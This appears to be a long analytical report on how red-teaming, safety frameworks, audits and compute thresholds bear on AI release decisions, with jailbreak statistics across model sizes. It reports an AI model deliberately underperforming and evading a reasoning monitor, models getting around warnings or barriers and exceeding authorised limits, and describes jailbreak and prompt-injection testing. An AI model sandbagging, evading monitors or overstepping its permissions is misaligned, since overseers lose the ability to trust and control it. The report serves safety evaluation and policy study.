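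A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would deceive testers unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. The best available safeguard is to keep monitoring the system in use, because it might behave differently there than it did in tests.

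The last premise requires a judgement about harm, and the people who make it are often not the people who would suffer the harm. The shop can put a price on a refund, but there is no agreed price for a biological attack, so developers instead argue about what an attacker would need. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one safeguard, because it expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Refusals, blocked answers and account bans could stop the attacker during those steps. This is a good argument for tolerating occasional safeguard failures, but OpenAI presents it as a hypothesis, and it would weaken if later models could give the same help in fewer steps.

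### One success rate, two decisions

The agent's 0.5% success rate can support opposite decisions, depending on what the agent can do. The figures here are invented. Strangers make 1,000 independent attempts a month, so the shop should expect 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 successes. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Suppose the worst the agent can do is pay one refund of up to $200 per email. Five successful attacks would then cost at most $1,000. If the agent saves $6,000 a month in staff time, the shop can reasonably release it and accept the fraud as a business expense.

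Suppose the agent also has a tool that can export the whole customer database without needing approval. The database has 40,000 records, and a leak costs the shop $10 per record. The first successful attack costs $400,000, while later ones add little because the data has already leaked. The shop should therefore focus on the chance of at least one success, which is 99.3% in the first month. On average, the first success comes after 200 attempts, or about six days.

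To keep the chance of a leak below 1% a month, the shop would need a success rate of about 0.001%, which is 500 times lower. Demonstrating that rate would take around 300,000 clean trials, by the rule for zero failures. It would be much easier to remove the export tool or have a person approve each export.

Even the refund calculation depends on details that a success rate leaves out. The original kettle email obtained three refunds, so a $200 limit on each refund would still allow $600 per email. The attempts also may not be independent. If a fraudster finds an email that works every time and sends it 500 times, the shop loses $100,000 at $200 each. A daily cap on the agent's total refunds would limit the loss in both cases.

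### A "critical" rating at 85%

In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues published results from their automated attacker, which tested Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. Their software reported an attack success rate of 85% and a risk level of "critical". It grades each finding by how fully the model complied and by the category of the request, but doesn't consider who would use the model, with what tools or behind which filters. Llama Scout would therefore get the same rating in a shop agent with a $200 cap as in one that could export the database.

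The 85% success rate apparently counts some refusals as successes. Of 674 attacks, the report classifies 401 (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial jailbreaks and 253 as refusals. It lists 573 findings, which is 85% of the attacks, but 152 of these are low severity. The other 421 equal the full and partial jailbreaks combined, which suggests that the low-severity findings were refusals. Without them, the success rate is 62.5%. The same language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the results, so it is more important that a human check the judgements.

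A rate of 62.5% is still high, and some of the successful attacks were serious, including one that produced working ransomware. Others were much less serious, though one of them, a software engineer job description in gendered language, was rated "high". The results give a company good reason not to rely on Llama Scout's own refusals. Whether it should use the model at all depends on what else would keep an attacker from causing harm.

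### How developers' frameworks use red-team results

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, High and Critical are levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Capability evaluations therefore determine how strong the safeguards have to be, and red-teaming helps show whether they are strong enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

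"Sufficiently minimized" is a judgement, with no published success rate at which OpenAI would stop a release. This lets the company consider what a successful attack would lead to, as the shop should with its refund and export tools, but it also makes a bad result easier to accept after the fact. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the rules may soon change.

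Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once set a more specific condition for deploying models above a certain level of danger. The 2024 version required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help with catastrophic harm. This requirement is close to the premise about testers' effort. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, thoroughly rewrote the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out plans, and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

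Evidence of weak safeguards no longer leads automatically to a pause at Anthropic. A written risk report could still be more informative than a pass-or-fail result, because Anthropic has to argue in it that the remaining risk is acceptable. The report's value to outsiders depends on how much of the evidence Anthropic publishes.

### The UK AI Security Institute's safeguard tests

AISI often measures how much work an attack takes, which is more useful than a success rate for judging whether attackers would persist. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, one procedure that works on nearly any forbidden question, and record how long it takes to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared the safeguards against biological misuse of two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than 7 hours for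 the other. But AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The roughly 40-fold increase in the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, to seven hours, shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but seven hours is still a short time for a determined group. It is also hard to estimate from expert times how long a novice would need, because a novice can use a published jailbreak without being able to find one. Time to a universal jailbreak is therefore most informative when the developer can quickly notice and block a published one. Developers can't do this for a model with public weights, so the effort of finding a jailbreak protects the model only until someone publishes one.

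AISI's results also depend on the access developers give it. A summary of an OpenAI announcement, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), describes tests of safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI began testing in May 2025, met OpenAI roughly weekly, and received special configurations and other resources that the public doesn't have. This access helped it find failures that outside attackers would have more trouble reproducing. Such findings are useful for repairing safeguards, but the added access makes it harder to estimate from the results how likely a real attacker is to succeed.

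CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, worked with OpenAI in the same period. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI to build an attack that worked about half the time. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this attack. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training compute exceeds a threshold. Article 55 doesn't set a pass mark or specify how many attacks providers must try.

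Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define acceptable risk in advance and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. The code lists red-teaming as one way to evaluate a model, along with benchmarks and human uplift studies. It also asks for safeguards that hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators.

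These duties fall on the company that provides the model, so the shop would normally have none of them for a support agent built on someone else's model. Article 15 separately requires companies that sell systems in areas the Act considers high-risk, such as hiring, to make those systems resistant to outsiders' attempts to change their behavior, for example by poisoning training data. Article 15 doesn't mention red-teaming, but it would be hard to show such resistance without attacking the system.

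The law therefore covers whether a developer tested at all and whether it kept records. The code somewhat constrains the premises about effort and tolerable harm, but signatories still largely choose their own standard of acceptable risk.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the rating did not come from red-teaming. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

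OpenAI tested this with benchmarks and with long experiments on real software. The experiments were dangerous-capability evaluations rather than red-teaming. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

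| Evidence | Kind of test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Dangerous-capability evaluation | Working attacks on both |
| Security challenges by the company Irregular | Dangerous-capability evaluation | 86 of 226 solved (GPT-5.6 Sol: 34) |
| Jailbreaks for help with hacking | Red-teaming of the model | 91.5% refused (Sol: 59%) |
| Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections | Replay of red-team attacks | 8.5% success within 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) |
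| Off-limits targets placed near very hard hacking tasks | Test of the model's own conduct | No attacks on them (Sol: 55.4%) |
| Instructions to evade monitoring | Stress test of a safeguard | Sometimes evaded the monitors |

The outside evidence for the Critical rating is weaker than OpenAI's own. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. The outside tests used different targets from OpenAI's, so the results don't contradict each other. OpenAI also had good reason to choose the higher rating if it was unsure, because that rating requires stronger safeguards.

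The injection results show why an outside test is useful. In OpenAI's own test, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. In Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell only by a factor of about three. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in its own test. Astra may therefore have improved more against GPT-Red than against other attackers, although the two tests also count failures differently. The 8.5% can't be compared with the rates given earlier for other companies' models, because those come from a different benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on that benchmark and 27.0% on Gray Swan's test, both within 15 attempts.

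OpenAI responded to the Critical rating by delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the early evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was not part of any test of Astra, as reasons for the urgency of these measures.

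Red-teaming presumably mattered most for the next question, whether the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's leaders decided that they were, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Both the leaders and the group drew on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI published only a summary because the full report could help attackers. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but without the full report, outsiders can't check how much the red-team results counted or whether any result would have stopped the launch.

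### GPT-6.1 Astra and two Anthropic releases

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This failure doesn't require an attacker, so a low jailbreak rate would not have answered the concern. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the tests, and it is unknown what part, if any, red-teaming played.

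The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet is also unclear. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though, in one test of mostly low-stakes office tasks, it tried to get around a warning or a barrier in 19% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%. OpenAI may have cared less about the rate itself than about whether the new model was better or worse than the last one.

Anthropic has used comparison with an earlier model more openly. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already in general use. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), and it found no new properties of concern in Opus 5. This argument saves work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. It also doesn't cover the risk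 from outside attackers, which the prompt-injection results given earlier for Opus 5 address.

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). A capability evaluation of the underlying model is relevant to both forms, but a test of Fable 5.1's extra safeguards provides little evidence about Mythos 5.1. The argument for releasing Mythos 5.1 has to rest more on who can use it, as does the argument for releasing Astra's restricted cybersecurity abilities.

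### The charge of security theatre

Critics have asked whether red-teaming affects release decisions at all. Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. They were criticizing the loosely defined red-teaming found in public statements and policy, and accepted that companies may use it effectively in private. They also proposed a list of questions that would make each exercise easier to judge.

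This criticism still applies to some public claims. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cited a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that the model was more robust. A reader of that summary can't tell how many people took part, how long they had or what they failed to break. The system card gives more detail, including confidence intervals for some tests, and acknowledges that its jailbreak tests cover only one layer of the safeguards.

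Red-teaming is more than a show of safety if its results change something. There is good evidence that it leads to repairs. OpenAI took less than a day to fix the flaws that CAISI found, and Reflection AI used failures from red-teaming to train Beam. There is less public evidence that red-teaming stops releases. Capability evaluations and an incident were the main reasons for Astra's delay, and tests of the model's own conduct reportedly stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers may have withheld other models because of red-team results without announcing it, so the public record could understate red-teaming's influence.

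A developer could answer the charge by stating in advance which results would block a release. The shop could announce that it won't release the agent if testers obtain more than one refund per email, or any data about another customer. If it released the agent despite such a result, people would know that the test hadn't affected the decision.

Majumdar and colleagues make the related criticism that red-teaming is only a small part of the toolkit AI safety needs. The cases above support this. OpenAI could not have chosen Astra's restrictions from jailbreak results alone, because those results don't show what the model can do once it complies.

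### Conflicts of interest and independent audit

A developer has an interest in passing its own tests, and outside testers don't fully remove this conflict of interest, because the developer usually decides whom to invite, what they may see and how long they have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. Readers then often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld an unfavourable result. A testing company that wants repeat business also has a reason not to embarrass its client, even if it never acts on that reason.

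Lack of time and access can weaken a test even when everyone acts in good faith. AISI examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitors, but made no claim about whether it would succeed. In some long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, which would make this kind of monitoring harder. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these limits, but it released the model without the results of the unfinished tests.

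Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits, in which outside experts use confidential information to check a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for the most capable AI systems generally. The second requires more access and less trust in what the company says, and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

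To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends that they disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also recommends measures to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors, as one oversees the auditors of US public companies.

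An audit would help most in verifying that the released system is the one tested, because an auditor could compare the two configurations directly. An auditor could also read the full Safeguards Report to check that the developer had not left out its worst results, and assess whether the testers' budget matched the threat model. It would still be difficult to establish that the tests covered enough attacks, since auditors can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, and a clean result from an auditor has the same statistical limits as one from the developer. An auditor could check the developer's reasoning about whether the remaining harm is tolerable, but that question is not purely technical, and the auditor would not have the authority to accept the risk for the public.

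Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from the audits it proposes. This is a reason to check whether the proposal creates unnecessary work for auditors, but it doesn't answer the argument that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own tests. The paper warns that audits could become box-ticking, and an audit that confirmed only that red-teaming had taken place would be open to the same charge of theatre.

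### When to test again

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions on which it depends and to expire when one of them stops being true. The same rule would work for red-team results. For the shop's agent, any of these events should trigger a new test:

- a new model, or a change to the hidden instructions or filters
- a new tool or permission, or a higher refund limit
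- new kinds of users, languages or channels, such as telephone calls
- a published jailbreak or a new attack family that could plausibly work on the agent
- a successful attack, or a near miss that someone noticed by chance
- an error in the original test

The size of the retest can depend on what changed. After a change to a filter, the shop could replay its old attacks and have a tester spend a day trying to bypass the new version. After adding an export tool, it would need to run a full campaign and estimate the harm again, because it made the old decision assuming that a successful attack would cost about $200.

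Astra's system card shows how soon such events can occur. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. An agent that works continuously may read far more outside material than one that answers a question and stops, and its user may not be watching. Earlier injection results would therefore be weak evidence about dots unless the tests had included similar conditions.

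The shop can also watch for signs that its estimates were wrong. It expected five successful attacks a month. If that rate were still correct, ten or more would occur in only about 3% of months, so the shop could reasonably suspend automatic refunds and investigate if it found ten undeserved refunds in a month. The cause might be a better attack or more attempts, and the agent's logs should help staff tell which. A low count offers limited reassurance because it includes only the thefts the shop noticed. Staff could find some of the others by checking a random sample of approved refunds by hand each week.

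## Model size and training compute as measures of risk

The EU's testing duties depend on a model's training compute, which the developer knows before anyone attacks the model. If training compute or model size were a good measure of risk, regulators and customers could skip much of the slow work of red-teaming. People often call both "size", but they measure different things.

### Parameters and operations

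A model's parameter count is the number of learned values in it. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For most language models, a rough formula connects the two:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, or short piece of text, in the training data, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and so does a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion. The smaller model takes far less compute to run and is easier to copy, but both fall on the same side of any training compute threshold.

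FLOP measures the total amount of computation, not its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI, can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year.

A model's parameter count can be ambiguous or unpublished. Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B has 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token, and either number could count as its size. Many developers of closed models don't publish a count.

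### What the law attaches to compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must test it, notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, explains that providers below the threshold have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and respecting copyright, and that a model starts to count as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP. It also cites an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which would put at least one model that anyone can download above the systemic-risk threshold.

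In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since revoked it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act now use the same threshold. California's law requires developers of models above it to publish a report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

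The American threshold is ten times the European one, but training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, fast enough to cover that difference in 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶, and warned that regulators might struggle to keep up.

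### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute make better predictions, a pattern called a scaling law. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and capable models can do more damage when misused. People also rely on capable models more, so their failures can do more harm. Each step weakens the connection, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

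They still prefer training compute to the alternatives, mainly because regulators can use it early. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. A cloud company renting out the chips can confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Cheating is difficult because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a less capable model. And because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly exempts small companies.

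Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to its danger than its size or training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes this point in favour of capability thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). But developers can't test a model before it exists, and by the time it does, they may already be using it internally.

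Heim and Koessler therefore propose compute as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results should help determine which safeguards the developer needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as it could drop any that proved unnecessary. EU law mostly works this way. It doesn't treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as too dangerous to release or assume that smaller ones are safe.

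In the formula for expected harm, this argument is mainly about *u* and *h*, because a more capable model gives a successful attacker more help. It may also apply to *N*, since popular models probably attract more attacks. It gives no reason to think that a larger model is easier or harder to break, which is what *s* measures.

### Hooker's objection

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters, and Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B.

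These examples are stronger evidence against parameter count as a measure than against compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so by the formula above, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Llama 3 8B still did better with less compute, which is some evidence against the view that compute determines capability.

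Hooker also objects that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Larger models tend to write more toxic text and to memorise more of their training data, which can then leak, but these effects appear in models far below either threshold. The thresholds must therefore rest on a belief that new dangers will appear at greater scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear and when.

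Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects what thresholds are for. If a threshold only selects models for a closer look, it can be wrong fairly often without doing much damage. This is a good answer for large, harmless models, which would only be evaluated unnecessarily, but a weaker one for small, dangerous models, because the law may not require anyone to evaluate a model that falls below the threshold.

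Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would select the same share of models however dangerous that year's models were. Developers also couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be above it, and that certainty is one of the main advantages of using compute. Heim and Koessler would keep a fixed threshold and update it, though they admit it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because models can then reach the same abilities with less compute. There would be reason to raise it if models just above it prove harmless, or if it starts to burden many small developers.

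### Capability that training compute leaves out

In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, says the small model could be nearly as capable as the larger one and still take less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A recital in the EU's AI Act partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but it doesn't mention the compute used to train the larger model. Fenwick adds that the Act allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators, so staying below 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't guarantee an exemption.

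*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler would leave it out of a model's total training compute because it adds so little, and because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so constant remeasurement would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a large gain in ability can accompany a tiny increase in the total. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so two versions with almost identical training compute can respond very differently to a harmful request.

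*Inference* is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But the gains level off, and the paper says that a model of GPT-4's ability probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

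Including inference in the threshold would be difficult. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens. If a user used 10,000 times as much compute on one hard problem, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one five-millionth of 10²⁵, too little to make a visible difference when added to the training compute. The inference compute of all users together can exceed the training compute, but that mostly measures the model's popularity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also points out that such a threshold would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

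*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) nevertheless recommends including inference in any measure of performance. This makes sense for capability tests, whose results mean little unless the testers report how much inference they allowed, but less sense for a filter that a developer has to apply before training.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging voluntary code. None of them attaches any duty to inference compute. The review omits the US state laws, but California's threshold also counts only the compute used to train and later modify a model. Ansari suggests that a model that uses enough inference compute might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to gain an ability that requires 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. The hundredfold reduction is illustrative, but even a much smaller one could bring a model below a threshold.

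Software around the model can also add capability. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent without further training when developers give it tools, memory and a program that lets it keep working towards a goal. Ansari still considers compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends them as a simple but imprecise way to select models for scrutiny. The main disagreement is about what else regulators need. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference itself and found that 15 could use technology already in commercial production. None would be adequate against a state that ran the model on its own behalf.

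### Whether larger models are harder to jailbreak

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 models to find out whether size predicts attack success. Each model received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models. The last column leaves out replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

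| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain requests | With templates | With templates, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 16.2% |
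| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.2% |

Within Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, larger models were much harder to jailbreak. Jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 6 to 18 for every model tested. Tests with plain requests therefore ranked the models almost correctly but greatly understated how vulnerable they all were.

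Size was a poor guide to vulnerability across model families. Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as against the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-3.5-mini also did better than Mixtral, which has 12 times as many parameters. Mixtral's result is less surprising if we count only the 13 billion parameters it uses for each token, but its age could also be the reason, since it is the oldest model in the test. DeepSeek-V3 has nine times as many parameters as the largest Qwen model and was about equally vulnerable.

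The experiment varied more than size. Pal ran the models below 8 billion parameters on a single chip with quantisation, which rounds the parameters to save memory. Pal used the others through commercial services, which may add their own filters. Phi always produced the most likely next word, while the small Qwen and Llama models sampled with some randomness. The judge also agreed less with a human checker on the models with the highest success rates.

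The unclear replies matter more than Pal's conclusions suggest. Without them, the two smaller Qwen models have almost the same rate, and nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Pal also switched from quantised local models to commercial services between those two sizes. The Llama results have a similar pattern. Removing every unclear reply is deliberately strict, and some may have contained harmful material, so the last column doesn't show that size is irrelevant. But the design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run, and Pal recognises that running one model both ways would have been the decisive check. Pal also says that Phi's lead over similar-sized models disappears when the unclear replies are removed, but its rate in the last column is still less than half that of every other small model.

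All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, where −1 would mean that every larger model was harder to jailbreak. They conclude from the p-value of 0.12 that size doesn't predict robustness. This conclusion is too strong, because with seven models the correlation would have to be about −0.79 or stronger to reach the usual standard of significance, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

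The results are better evidence that other differences between models can outweigh size. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on Mistral-7B and 29.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, which has about the same number of parameters. This comparison depends on a judge that may count too many attacks as successful, since a preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm. A second, rule-based judge made Llama-3.1-8B look like the most vulnerable model, partly because the judge failed to recognise refusals containing curly apostrophes.

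### Attacks that adapt to the model

Pal and, separately, Niloy and Rahaman sent the same prompts to every model. Results differ when the attacker tailors the attack to each target. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised attacks on each open model using that model's internal calculations. Success peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Google's Gemma, rather than rising or falling steadily with size. They warn against interpreting these peaks as evidence of a critical size.

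*JailBound*'s strongest attacks succeeded between 50.1% and 74.8% of the time against 11 models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. The lowest rate was against a version of Mistral-7B, the easiest model to attack in Niloy and Rahaman's test. Llama-3.1-8B resisted attacks far better than Mistral in that test but worse in *JailBound*. The two tests used different judges and perhaps different versions of the models, but the reversal is a reason not to treat robustness as a fixed property of a model, like its parameter count.

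Larger models can also be more vulnerable to attack. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on distilled DeepSeek models of five sizes. GCG, which searches for strings that make a model comply, succeeded 33.4% of the time on the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55.3% on the one with 32 billion, with a dip to 35.9% at 14 billion. Over the same range, the success rate of plain requests rose much less, from 34.4% to 40.0%, as did that of persuasion, from 15.9% to 19.4%. Most of the added vulnerability was therefore specific to certain attacks. The paper suggests that safety training had not kept pace with the models' growing abilities.

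HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark from 2024, found no relationship between model size and robustness. Pal reports that it compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within the same families and attributed differences in robustness to training data and methods.

### How the results could fit together

The type of attack, the way the models ran, or both must account for some of the difference between HarmBench's results and Pal's. HarmBench tested few of the very small models that did worst in Pal's experiment, which may explain part of the difference. But Pal also found a large drop between 7 and 72 billion parameters, which is almost exactly HarmBench's range.

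The effect of model size on risk could depend on the type of attack. A published template is the same for every model, and a larger model may be better at recognising the harmful request inside it, especially if its safety training included similar templates. A search such as GCG keeps changing the attack until it finds a weakness in the target model, so recognising familiar tricks helps less. A larger model can also be more vulnerable when a request is in an encoding that smaller models cannot read.

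Safety training could make robustness either rise or fall with model size. If a company puts most of its safety work into its largest model, size will appear to protect against attacks. If it distils the same abilities into several models with little safety training, the larger ones will be better at carrying out harmful requests and no better at refusing them. Model family would then predict robustness better than size does, as Phi's results suggest.

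The attacker's size may matter as well. Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in about 6,000 conversations. Harm scores tended to rise with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's (r = 0.51). But average harm varied more between attackers than between targets, so much of the correlation could come from the attackers alone. Willingness to attack didn't follow size closely. Llama-3.1-8B refused to take part 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.3%. If larger attackers are more effective, a released model could become easier to jailbreak as better attackers appear, even though its own size stays the same.

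A better experiment would take one model family, give every size the same safety training, run all the models in the same way, and attack each with both templates and searches. None of these studies did that. For now, it is reasonable to suspect that a small model has weak safeguards, particularly if it has fewer than a few billion parameters, but being large is not evidence that a model's safeguards work.

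### A small agent and a large model without tools

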